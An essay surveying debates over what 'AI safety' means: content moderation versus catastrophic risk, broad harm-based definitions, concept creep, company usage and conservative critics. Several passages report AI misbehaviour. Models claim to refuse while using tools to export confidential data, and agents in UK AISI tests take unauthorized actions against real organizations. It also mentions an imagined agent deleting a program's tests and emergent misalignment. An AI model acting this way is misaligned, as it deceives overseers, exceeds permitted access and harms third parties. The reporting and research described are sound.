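The comparison is convincing about expertise, because a microbiologist who can tell whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen has no special ability to judge whether a picture of a nurse is a stereotype. The comparison also answers the suspicion that separation is a polite way of dropping the work on bias. The United States has a separate agency for workplace discrimination, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and people don't take this to mean that discrimination is unimportant.

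The objection is less convincing against the institutes that existed in 2024. OSHA inspects workplaces and fines employers, while the American AI Safety Institute was supposed to develop standards and testing methods. An organization can hire different people for different tests, as the British institute planned to do for weapons, loss of control and effects on society. Albergotti's worry about capacity still applies to budgets and attention. If a director has one budget for "safety" and must show results each year, work that produces a yearly score has an advantage. In the GPT-4 system card, that work was content moderation.

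### Contested speech and agreed dangers

The political argument is that a shared name will lead people who disagree about what a chatbot may say to also disagree about dangers they would otherwise agree on. Albergotti wrote that combining the issues exposes all of them to "toxic political discourse" and reduces their chances of success.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum developed this argument in 2024, starting with two questions for an imaginary survey. The first was whether developers should modify chatbots so that they don't give out harmful information, such as how to make poison from household ingredients. The second was whether developers should modify them so that they don't express harmful opinions, such as jokes about religious figures. Based on conversations with people outside the movement rather than a poll, the contributor expected almost everyone to agree with the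 first change and a great many to disagree strongly with the second.

The contributor borrowed an explanation from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought that abstract slogans hide disagreement because each supporter interprets them differently. On this view, supporters of "safety" would learn what they had backed only when someone else was choosing the restrictions. In the post, the contributor therefore urged effective altruists to say openly that some restrictions are bad, such as requiring an AI's answers to conform to Xi Jinping Thought or favor certain companies' products. The contributor also asked them to distinguish requests for help poisoning a neighbor from requests for help writing a defense of Pol Pot.

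Christiano had a similar worry about the word "alignment." In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, he put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%. He feared that companies would use alignment methods to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive" chatbots and present them as successes, and that frustrated users would then turn against alignment itself. In his view, alignment would let each developer decide whether its systems write sexual content or discuss politics, and alignment researchers did not need to take a side.

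Judging by some of the replies, this seems to have been happening already. One commenter knew of at least one person who had bought an expensive machine to train models independently because Stability AI had delayed a new version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it without sexual images. Another asked whether anyone still cared about existential risk, or whether it was "all now about making sure ChatGPT doesn't oppose abortion or whatever." Christiano answered that most people in alignment cared more about long-term risks, and that even in the work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than political correctness. Stephen Casper, who wrote a reply in favor of closer ties with people working on near-term harms, said he didn't disagree with Christiano about the danger of a backlash, but thought the existential-risk community's neglect of near-term work was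 a bigger danger.

This evidence shows that some people made the connection, but it doesn't establish that many did. Krueger, who has watched the term change for a decade, thinks that technology companies and the Trump administration have used its association with "wokeness" to dismiss other concerns, including extinction. Yet he does not think the confusion has harmed the discussion too badly. He also doubts that bias is a concern for only one party, since later studies found models biased against conservatives.

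Others in the community thought outsiders' opinions were not worth managing. In 2022, Yitz warned on LessWrong that censorship was giving AI safety a bad name. One commenter replied that anyone doing interesting work will attract hostile remarks. The commenter added that nearly all real thinking online happens in essays and that tweets about the community were a distraction. Yitz answered that politicians and business leaders care about public perception and would avoid a field they associated with censors. The commenter advised giving up on working with them, saying that a fight over popularity would waste the forum's reputation and fail anyway.

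This position is consistent for someone who expects research alone to solve the problem, but it makes less sense for anyone who wants laws, because legislators need votes. Another participant compared tweets to a barometer, which can warn of a storm even if you don't care how it works. Yitz had suggested ways to make restrictions less noticeable to users, but the commenter thought companies should make them blatant, so that people could trust that nobody was deceiving them. That point applies to any plan for new names, because a better name for AI safety would not make users any happier about a hidden filter.

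### An inoffensive model can still be out of control

The technical argument for separate names is that a model that never writes anything offensive may still do things its developers cannot control, like the imagined agent that deletes a program's tests overnight.

Testers have since found large gaps between what models refuse in words and what they do with tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools and tried to get them to misuse confidential data. Every model sometimes refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols and, at the same time, used its tools to look up and export the data. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) put matching requests to five smaller models with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10–52% of the harmful requests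 refused in chat led to an unsafe action when the model had tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), several other groups have reported agents that recognize an action as unsafe and take it anyway.

The experiments with matching requests concern misuse more than loss of control, because they involved a user asking for something harmful. An incident in 2026 came closer to the older fear of losing control. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Rules against slurs or erotica don't address this behavior. Filters against hacking might have stopped some of it, but the testers had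 turned off such filters for the OpenAI model that took the other two actions.

Some evidence weighs against separating the two completely. Researchers have found that training a model only on insecure code can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and even to call for the eradication of humanity, an effect they call emergent misalignment. If one fault can spread this widely, sudden abuse from a chatbot might be a symptom of a more serious problem.

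Insults would be a poor guide to what else is wrong with a model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on thirteen narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including abuse, discrimination, deception and help with weapons. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which of these they did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the spread of misalignment from narrow training is more fragile than earlier work implied, and that even a superficial feature such as the length of the training answers can change the results. A model that starts insulting people after training on programming exercises therefore deserves an investigation, but politeness is not evidence that anyone can control a model.

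### Where to draw the line

Anyone who wants separate names has to decide how to classify a chatbot's refusal to help with a pathogen, which is content moderation by method and catastrophic-risk work by outcome. Common tests of refusal group requests by method. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test specifically for biological risks, describes general tests that cover hate speech, harassment, cybercrime and weapons together. Advocates of separate names would presumably classify the refusal by outcome, because otherwise catastrophic-risk work would exclude one of the clearest protections against mass death.

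But they don't agree on which outcomes. In their examples, Yudkowsky separates extinction from unfair loans, Albergotti separates weapons and nuclear war from social questions, and the Effective Altruism Forum contributor separates restrictions that nearly everyone accepts from those that many people resent. The contributor's main example of a restriction almost everybody would support was a rule against giving out a recipe for household poison. Such a recipe might kill a family, which falls far short of extinction, so a company that adopted all three distinctions would still not know what to call the rule.

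"Catastrophic" also involves choices about values. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, sets the threshold for safety at less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The reasoning is that anyone who could get the risk that low could probably get it much lower. But few people would call a 49% chance safe, and the cutoff of a billion deaths is also a choice. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter raised the view that AI could concentrate power in so few hands that the result would be worse than extinction. Christiano had little sympathy for this view and thought anyone who held it should argue for it openly. The definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's future, and people with different politics will disagree about which futures count as lost.

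People disagree more about the remedies than about the definition. Restricting open-source models, Aguirre's own example of a precise concern, might keep a weapon from a terrorist but would also keep a tool from a student. The forum contributor thought some people would rather accept a small chance of annihilation than live with bots that push certain opinions. People would still agree much more readily on whether a billion people had died than on whether a joke was offensive. Separate names could keep arguments about jokes out of the discussion of mass death, but people would go on arguing about how likely it is and how much freedom to give up to prevent it.

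## The case for one broad meaning

Alondra Nelson holds that safety work was always broad and that the British narrowed it. She told Albergotti that the American approach covered young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the algorithmic surveillance of workers, and that all of these issues had some support in both parties. This partly answers the fear that a broad term will drive conservatives away, since a voter who resents diversity rules for image generators may still want protection from scammers who use cloned voices to defraud the elderly.

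Her best evidence is the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which she oversaw. Its first principle is "Safe and Effective Systems," and Wang notes in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) that safety there includes dealing with discrimination and bias. So an official American document used the broad sense before Harris's speech in London.

But "always" is an overstatement. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as a young field that developed around the danger of extinction and was interested in social consequences only where humanity's survival was at stake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad meaning at length but still write that the catastrophic one is as old as the phrase. Nelson's side loses little by giving up the historical claim, because its better arguments are about which meaning is more useful now.

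### Safety on whose terms?

Nelson made one of those arguments in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", an article she wrote with the philosopher Seth Lazar for *Science* in July 2023. They wrote that people use unchecked digital technologies to gain power and money, harming human rights, social justice and democracy, and that AI safety therefore had to include protecting those values. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the article as a case against a narrow technical approach and for a "sociotechnical" one, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

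According to Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, whether a hospital's AI system is safe depends on its context, including whether doctors can detect bias in its diagnoses and whether the hospital relies on it to make up for a shortage of staff. A laboratory test of the model would miss both. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that designers can build safety into whole systems but never into a model alone, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that leaving safety to technical experts strengthens the technology industry's hold on other institutions.

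Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT draws a more surprising argument for including more people from the mathematics of misaligned AI. He presented it in November 2023 at a Stanford workshop that Lazar helped organize for safety and fairness researchers. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, reconstruct it as follows. Suppose a person cares about several independent features of the world but can measure only some of them, and so gives a machine a goal that counts only those. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps optimizing this goal will eventually produce states that are arbitrarily bad by the person's real values, because it improves the features it counts by sacrificing the others. For example, a video service that counts hours watched but not hours slept can keep increasing viewing time by cutting into its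 users' sleep.

Hadfield-Menell then reinterpreted the theorem, replacing one person who cares about many features with many people who each care about a different one. If the designers leave out the feature one person cares about, that person ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. The theorem therefore supports both worrying about misaligned machines and giving more people a say in what the machines optimize.

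Some of the audience doubted how well this applies to real systems. The conclusion may not follow if the features are connected so that what helps the included people also helps the excluded ones. The theorem also doesn't cover how to divide up research. Someone who works only on runaway machines could accept all of it and consult the public about the machines' goals.

Deep Ganguli of Anthropic also described to the workshop an attempt to do that, in which researchers asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. The public's rules differed significantly from the company's. When the researchers trained one model on each set, the two performed equally well on general tests, and the model with the public's rules was slightly less biased.

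Lazar and Nelson's critics can accept that AI disasters have social causes without accepting that every social wrong is a safety problem. Plane crash investigators may look at the pilots' working hours and the airline's finances, but their aim is still to prevent crashes. John Tasioulas, who directed an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, presumably thinks human rights are important. But after the Bletchley summit he complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover human rights and the UN's development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun" (reported in Fearnley and Habli, 2025, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*).

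### A field defined by harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a definition, which they call the Safety Conception, that would exclude some of those values. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect many researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but find that in practice the same community treats bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

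Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the broad conception with two rivals. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception makes it a branch of safety engineering, so a project counts only if it uses engineers' methods, such as listing the ways a system could fail and estimating how likely each one is. To choose among the three, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept it would be best to have, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They say a good concept of AI safety should both explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help reduce the harm AI does.

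Limiting AI safety to catastrophic risk explains the field poorly, they argue, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for training a model on human ratings, or for finding out what happens inside it, work in much the same way whether the harm is an insult or a massacre. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. If AI permanently deprived people of political power by undermining democracy, it would do so through processes that researchers on social harms already study. The Engineering Conception has the opposite defect, since it would exclude Bostrom's argument about why machines might seek resources, which is philosophy, not engineering.

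To test which definition would reduce harm more, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community run on each. Under their own definition, funders choose projects and officials choose advisers by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. Under the Catastrophic Conception, work on present or smaller harms automatically gets lower priority. Two papers could then report similar experiments, but only the one that discussed future systems would count as safety research. In practice, people who already believed in the catastrophic view would write that paper. A company could also talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation.

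Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their arguments apply to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, so a new label would not settle the dispute. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also want researchers who study toxic outputs to follow work on what happens inside models, and those who study deceptive AI to learn from work on misinformation.

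The broad meaning covers only part of what concerns fairness researchers. A study of whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women would count as AI safety, because it aims to prevent a harm. A study of whether a company has legitimate authority to let software decide who gets hired might not count, and neither might a plan for holding the company accountable afterward, which aims mainly at justice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini put questions of power and legitimacy largely outside the field, although Lazar and Nelson had made power central to their case. Some reformers also dislike "safety" as a frame for policy even when it covers their concerns. Two weeks after Harris's speech, Chen (2023) pointed out in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that the speech had tied policymaking to "safe AI" despite its attention to current harms.

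Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test favors their answer. If the purpose of the concept is to reduce the harms of AI, a field that may consider all of those harms will do better than one that may consider only some. Someone who thought the purpose was to prevent human extinction could use the same method to arrive at the Catastrophic Conception. The argument also seems to prove too much, because restricting the field to AI excludes projects just as restricting it to catastrophe does. A field free to reduce any kind of harm might spend its money on malaria.

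Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe. They answer that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and that funders will still choose it if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect it doesn't. This works only if funders can estimate how much harm each project would prevent, and nobody can do that for an event that has never happened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that work on existing systems is much easier to carry out and assess. A funder who has to justify each grant will tend to favor such work for that reason, whatever its merit.

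Part of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is out of date. They objected that under the Catastrophic Conception, experiments on current models count as safety research only if one assumes that the results will carry over to future ones. By 2026, British testers had watched AI agents take unauthorized action against real organizations, which researchers can study without assuming anything about future models. But this also blurs the distinction between present and future systems, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted. Häggström, who works mostly on existential risk, had proposed in 2024 to stop calling the two kinds of concern "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts thought the critical systems might arrive within the decade. He still finds "AI ethics" and "AI safety" convenient names for an existing division of labor, though he accepts that there are gray areas between them.

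Häggström also questions the assumption, behind many of these quarrels, that attention to one kind of harm must come at the expense of the other. Alarm about a machine takeover might make people more interested in all of AI's effects, and he thinks the little evidence available points that way. If he is right, defenders of catastrophic-risk research have less to fear from a shared field than they think, and defenders of research on bias have less to fear from separate fields.

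### What 383 papers covered

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) approached the question in *AI Safety for Everyone* by reviewing published research. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, for papers containing both a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe," "robust" or "align." The papers also had to mention some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. To catch influential work that the databases missed, they followed citations from 11 well-known papers, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," and found 117 more.

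They then read the titles and abstracts, followed by the full texts. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one very specific use. This left 383 papers, which they sorted into eight kinds of risk. The table lists these risks from most to least common.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A program misreads blurred or wrongly labeled pictures |
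| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a system reached its decision |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system is for |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system pursues goals that people do not share |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot causes damage while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters a picture slightly to fool a program |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after a model's training |
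| Undesirable behavior | A machine rewrites itself or resists correction |

The few papers that deal directly with existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field is much wider than its association with extinction suggests, and that it continues older work on the safety of technologies such as aircraft and medicines. They warn that this association may keep out researchers who do not share the existential-risk community's philosophy, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. Yitz and Albergotti had the opposite worry, that disputes over chatbots' speech would discredit work on catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not want to drop existential risk, which they call a significant area of research and policy debate.

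The result depends heavily on the search terms. Machine learning researchers routinely call a program "robust" if it copes with messy data, so including the word must have helped put noise and outliers at the top of the table. The check for a safety motive will have removed some papers on these topics, but some of the rest may be by engineers who wanted a reliable classifier and never thought of their work as "AI safety."

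The search also left out most preprints (papers posted before peer review) and all discussion on LessWrong and the existential-risk community's other forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps. They finished searching on November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the review covers none of the government institutes' work.

The papers in the review are good evidence that peer-reviewed work on making AI safe extends well beyond preventing extinction, but poor evidence that it has traditionally included moderating what chatbots say. None of the review's eight categories is discrimination or forbidden speech, although some of the papers discuss privacy and ethics, and the review mentions bias in its conclusions.

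### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, at the University of York, ask how the broad meaning came about, but do not say whether it is better. They borrow the idea of "concept creep", the gradual widening of a harm-related concept, from the psychologist Nick Haslam. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. Later they extended the word to milder behavior, such as a single unintended act against an equal. Haslam calls this vertical creep. They also extended it to new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating someone online, and he calls this horizontal creep.

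Fearnley and Habli measure creep against a definition from safety engineering, where a safe system is commonly one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and industries differ in how much risk they judge acceptable. They chose this baseline because AI researchers have borrowed many of the engineers' methods, and because international standards for electronic systems and for cars already use it. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* notes that no standards body or international organization has yet supplied a shared, formal definition of AI safety.

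From this baseline, "safety" has crept in both directions. Engineers traditionally counted death, injury and severe psychological damage as harms to health. AI researchers now also count anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on a chatbot. This is one way content moderation has become part of safety, since some researchers whom Fearnley and Habli cite want safety tests to cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content because of their possible effects on users' wellbeing.

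The horizontal additions are existential risk and systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or the erosion of democracy. Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as a new kind of concern because it involves speculative future systems and goes beyond physical harm to include the loss of human autonomy and of humanity's ability to shape its own future.

Yudkowsky and Nelson each treat their own meaning of "AI safety" as the original one, but an engineer who certifies brakes would consider both recent.

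It is less awkward for Yudkowsky than for Nelson, however. The engineers' definition centers on death, and a machine that killed everyone would plainly harm human health. The scale and the kind of machine would be new, but the type of harm would not. Fearnley and Habli's argument works better for futures in which people survive but lose control of their lives. Unfair loans and damaged democracies are further from the baseline, since they need not injure anyone or break anything.

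How much the meaning of "safety" has stretched also depends on which earlier use is the baseline. Besides engineers, trust and safety teams used the word for their work on hate speech and harassment on websites long before ChatGPT, and that use spread to AI when their employers or methods did. Some of what looks like one concept stretching may therefore be two trades using the same word for different work. If the baseline is the first use of the full phrase "AI safety," the starting point is Yampolskiy's writing about superintelligence rather than the engineers' definition.

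The older meaning is not necessarily better. Schools have good reason to deal with online bullying even though the 1970s definition of bullying left it out. Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the wider meaning of safety, including a fuller view of how different risks affect each other. They also think it could improve "safety cases," a developer's structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, because developers could no longer assume that "safety" means physical safety and would have to say which harms they cover. The drawbacks they list are quarrels within the field and an overloaded, ill-defined discipline. They warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word could become useless in practice.

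Habli's earlier paper had called for a concept that was both "expansive and specific," open to many kinds of harm but still reliant on engineers' specialist methods. That combination is attractive, but using a broad term does not make people specify which harms they mean. A nuclear operator writes a detailed safety case because a regulator expects one. A company that faces no such demand can call its product safe without saying what it is safe from.

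### "Safety" in company documents

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied what companies do with that freedom. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots are widely used, and searched each company's website for pages containing any of seven words, among them "safety," "harm," "trust" and "responsibility." They took the top 25 results for each and filtered them for relevance, which left 75 documents by July 2025. They labeled what each document discussed, then examined its wording for signs of who was claiming authority over what.

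The companies wrote at length about responsibility, which they spread among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but they were much less clear about who would answer for an actual harm. They also cited their own expertise as a reason to let them lead. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the "cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. All three companies welcomed some regulation, but Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible," and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability rules. De and colleagues argue that the companies also left themselves room to fail by describing safety as a process that never ends.

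De and colleagues conclude that this way of talking strengthens the companies' authority and limits outside oversight. *AI Safety* (2024) had similarly warned that racist policing software, discriminatory insurance pricing and programs that hold down gig workers' pay could all flourish under the label of "safe AI."

De and colleagues favor a broad meaning of safety that includes equal access, transparency and accountability as well as the absence of harm. Their own findings complicate the case for it. If a company's safety committee decides matters of safety, then counting children's wellbeing, political bias and bioweapons as safety gives that committee more to decide. A narrow meaning doesn't protect against company influence either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that companies can use talk of distant catastrophe to put off regulation.

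The study has limits, several of which De and colleagues point out. They read only public documents, so they cannot say what the companies do internally. They covered just three companies, and their method depends on interpretation. Their search terms included "responsibility" and "accountability", so it is unsurprising that responsibility came up in the documents. They also did not compare "safety" with other terms, so they cannot show that it serves a company better than "privacy" or "quality" would. A company's lawyers would probably advise it not to accept liability voluntarily, whichever term it used.

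Their conclusion is also hard to test, as one of their examples shows. Google wrote that some uses of AI could change society so much that it would be undemocratic to let companies set the standards. De and colleagues take this as a further claim to authority, because treating such cases as exceptions leaves Google in charge of the ordinary ones. They may be right, but if they treat both a company's claim to decide and its admission that it should not as signs of the same ambition, it is hard to think of a statement that would count against their conclusion.

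## Whether conservative critics distinguish moderation from catastrophic risk

In March 2024, an attendee at the White House advisory panel worried that conservatives would come to see "AI safety" as another name for "woke AI." Several prominent people on the American right have since described it in roughly that way. But a critic may have separate reasons for rejecting chatbot rules and research on catastrophe, so attacking both does not necessarily mean he has confused them. Not all of the best-known critics came out of the conservative movement. Marc Andreessen and David Sacks are technology investors allied with Donald Trump, while Steve Bannon, a populist who was once Trump's chief strategist, opposes them on much of this.

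### Andreessen's two arguments and one list

Andreessen helped create an early web browser and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). UnHerd (2024) reported that he endorsed Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton before he turned to Trump. In June 2023, about a year before he endorsed Trump, he published a long essay against what he considered a panic about AI.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) addressed five fears about AI separately. The first was that AI would kill everyone, and the second was that it would ruin society through "harmful" outputs such as hate speech and misinformation. He rejected both, but with different arguments.

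He argued that AI would not cause human extinction because it is mathematics and code, which people own and control. AI is not alive, he said, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. He also called the fear unscientific because believers could not say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was near. His first argument does not answer Bostrom's paperclip example, in which a machine needs only a goal that somebody gave it to become dangerous. The second was a fair challenge in 2023, when most of the evidence was theoretical.

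Marc Andreessen based his case against restricting AI outputs on social media, which he knew well as a longtime member of Facebook's board. He accepted that any service must forbid some things, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But once a company has the means to remove the worst material, he argued, governments and activists will keep pressing it to remove more. He expected the fight over AI to matter far more than the fight over social media, because AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world." Someone could accept this whole argument and still fear a machine takeover.

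Andreessen also knew that the name was disputed. He wrote that "AI safety" was originally used by people who feared AI would kill us, that they were frustrated at losing the term, and that some of them now wanted to use "AI notkilleveryoneism," which he thought was at least clear. But he got other parts of the history wrong. He said people worried about social harms used the word "alignment," although the existential-risk community had long used it for its own technical problem. He also thought the people worried about social harms had branched off from that community, but work on hate speech and bias had developed separately.

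Andreessen blurred the distinction between people who worry about catastrophic risk and people who want speech restrictions when he discussed their motives. He used an economists' theory about the prohibition of alcohol to divide supporters of regulation into "Baptists," who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers," who profit from it. He then put the "AI safety expert," the "AI ethicist" and the "AI risk researcher" in one profession whose members "are paid to be doomers." In notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs objected that the people who worry about AI are mostly not the people who want speech codes, and that Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke."

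Andreessen agreed with the fifth fear, that AI would help bad people do bad things, and wanted to address it with existing laws and defensive uses of AI. So in 2023 he accepted the danger behind the pathogen case, dismissed the danger behind the unsupervised agent, and regarded most restrictions on speech as censorship. These positions may be wrong, but he did not reach them by confusing content moderation with catastrophic risk.

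Four months later, Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto." Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes its list of enemies, which he described as bad ideas rather than bad people. The list includes "existential risk," "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" alongside "sustainability," "stakeholder capitalism" and "de-growth." He called them different names for one "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life that had lasted six decades.

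Andreessen's list merges content moderation with catastrophic risk, and he cannot have done so out of ignorance, since he had explained the difference in June. Each item on the long list can serve as a reason to slow or restrict business and technology, which is a broader theme than censorship. Andreessen thought that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder." 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* pointed out that investors like him stand to gain if markets alone determine how people use technology.

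By December 2024 he was talking mostly about speech. He told the journalist Bari Weiss in an interview that AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning. He said AI companies had watched social networks build such machines over a decade and had decided to do it up front. He called the result "100% intentional" and gave Gemini's Black George Washington as an example. In UnHerd's account of the interview, he says nothing about extinction, so these remarks don't show whether he distinguishes content moderation from catastrophic risk.

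He was right that company employees write policies and build them into chatbots. "From the beginning" is an exaggeration, because GPT-3 had not learned to refuse anything. Google certainly intended to produce varied pictures, but it said it did not intend to produce Black founding fathers.

Mike Solana, who also works for an investment firm, shares Andreessen's dislike of content moderation and is just as hostile to "woke AI," but he distinguishes these issues from catastrophic risk. He told Albergotti that the confusion of terms was "totally absurd." There was obviously a difference, he said, between protecting civilization from extinction and checking whether enough women in headscarves appear when someone asks for a picture of an auto mechanic.

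### Sacks, the *All-In* podcast and Mowshowitz's reply

Sacks also came to the subject from investing, but he has been a conservative for longer than Andreessen. In 1995 he and the investor Peter Thiel published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on multiculturalism at Stanford. He co-hosts the podcast *All-In*, and from 2025 until early 2026 he was Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. In 2024 he called AI a wonderful tool but described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a potential successor species," and he found it unsettling that OpenAI existed to build AGI. He clearly understood the worry about catastrophic risk then, and seems to have shared some of it.

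In mid-2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban, and the company had recently hired several people who had worked on AI for the Biden administration. The hosts of *All-In* then devoted part of an episode to Anthropic and its allies. They agreed several times that AI posed an existential risk. They also accused effective altruists, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Anthropic of seeking global control of AI, linked this to the Biden administration's diversity policies, and said it had led to woke AI such as the images of a Black George Washington.

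Sacks made much the same case in his own posts. He wrote of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" and of effective altruist billionaires with a history of funding left-wing causes, and said their goal was a "massive power grab" by bureaucrats and global institutions. This groups advocates of content moderation with people who warn about catastrophic risk, without treating the risks themselves as the same. It also doesn't address whether the catastrophic risk is real, and if it is, the politics of the people who warn about it do not make it smaller.

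Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and takes the danger of extinction seriously, replied. He agreed that some people, including some in the Biden administration, wanted to use AI policy to promote left-wing values, but said, "Those are different people." He thought that efforts to prevent extinction were at best indifferent to diversity programs, and that Google had made its strange pictures on its own. He denied that Anthropic or Open Philanthropy wanted to pause AI development, and noted that Amodei argued publicly for beating China. Anthropic had also hired policy staff with Republican ties.

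Mowshowitz also complained that the hosts called anyone skeptical of AI a "doomer," whether the person feared extinction, lost jobs or unfair software, and then used each group's views to attack the others. He wrote that Sacks similarly took the most extreme thing any member of a group had once said and attributed it to the whole group. One example was the charge that doomers had tried to ban models that people now use every day. A few had proposed such limits, and Mowshowitz had criticized them at the time.

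He was unsure how much of this was deliberate. He accused Sacks of obvious bad faith, but thought the hosts might be sincerely confused on some points, because they did not seem to imagine machines much smarter than people. At times they seemed to use "existential risk" to mean job losses.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune (2025) that the field was far from the unified movement Sacks described. Even a map by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, shows hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs.

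Mowshowitz makes the stronger case about people's motives, though he relies partly on knowing them personally. His reply is weaker about institutions. Elizabeth Kelly, one of the Biden officials whom Anthropic hired, had directed the American AI Safety Institute, whose mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to algorithmic discrimination. That mandate would have given conservatives some reason to think the two causes were linked, even if their supporters disliked each other.

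### "Orwellian AI"

Sacks gave his fullest account of the connection in the a16z podcast episode *David Sacks: AI, Crypto, China, Dems, and SF* (November 3, 2025). He said "woke AI" was too weak a term because it "somehow trivializes" the problem. He preferred "Orwellian AI," meaning AI that lies and rewrites history to serve the people in power, as DeSoto also reported in *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*.

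In the interview, Sacks argued roughly as follows. AI is becoming the main way people get information, so whoever controls its answers controls much of what the public knows. Several states have passed laws against algorithmic discrimination, which can make a developer liable if a model's output disadvantages a protected group. The developer cannot foresee every use, so it can comply only by building in a "DEI layer" that withholds or distorts some answers. Meanwhile, he argued, the left needs a catastrophe to justify taking control of the economy, and fear of AI is replacing fear of climate change. Regulation passed out of fear then gives the government power over what AI tells people, which "dovetails" with an older wish to censor. This is how, Sacks said, the trust and safety apparatus of social media would be "ported over" to AI.

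The argument is that people use fear of catastrophe to control information. It does not depend on confusing offensive speech with mass killing, but several of the factual claims used to support it are wrong.

Sacks blamed the distorted pictures partly on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he said had about 20 pages of language on diversity, equity and inclusion. The whole order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and its section on equity and civil rights takes up only a few. OpenAI had begun varying the people in DALL·E 2's pictures in July 2022, fifteen months before Biden signed the order, so companies evidently did not need it to make them do this.

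He described Colorado's law as if a chatbot might break it by saying something bad about illegal immigrants. As passed in 2024, the law covered systems that help make decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, so it would rarely apply to an answer in an ordinary conversation. He had a stronger point when he asked how a developer could anticipate every decision in which a customer might use its model.

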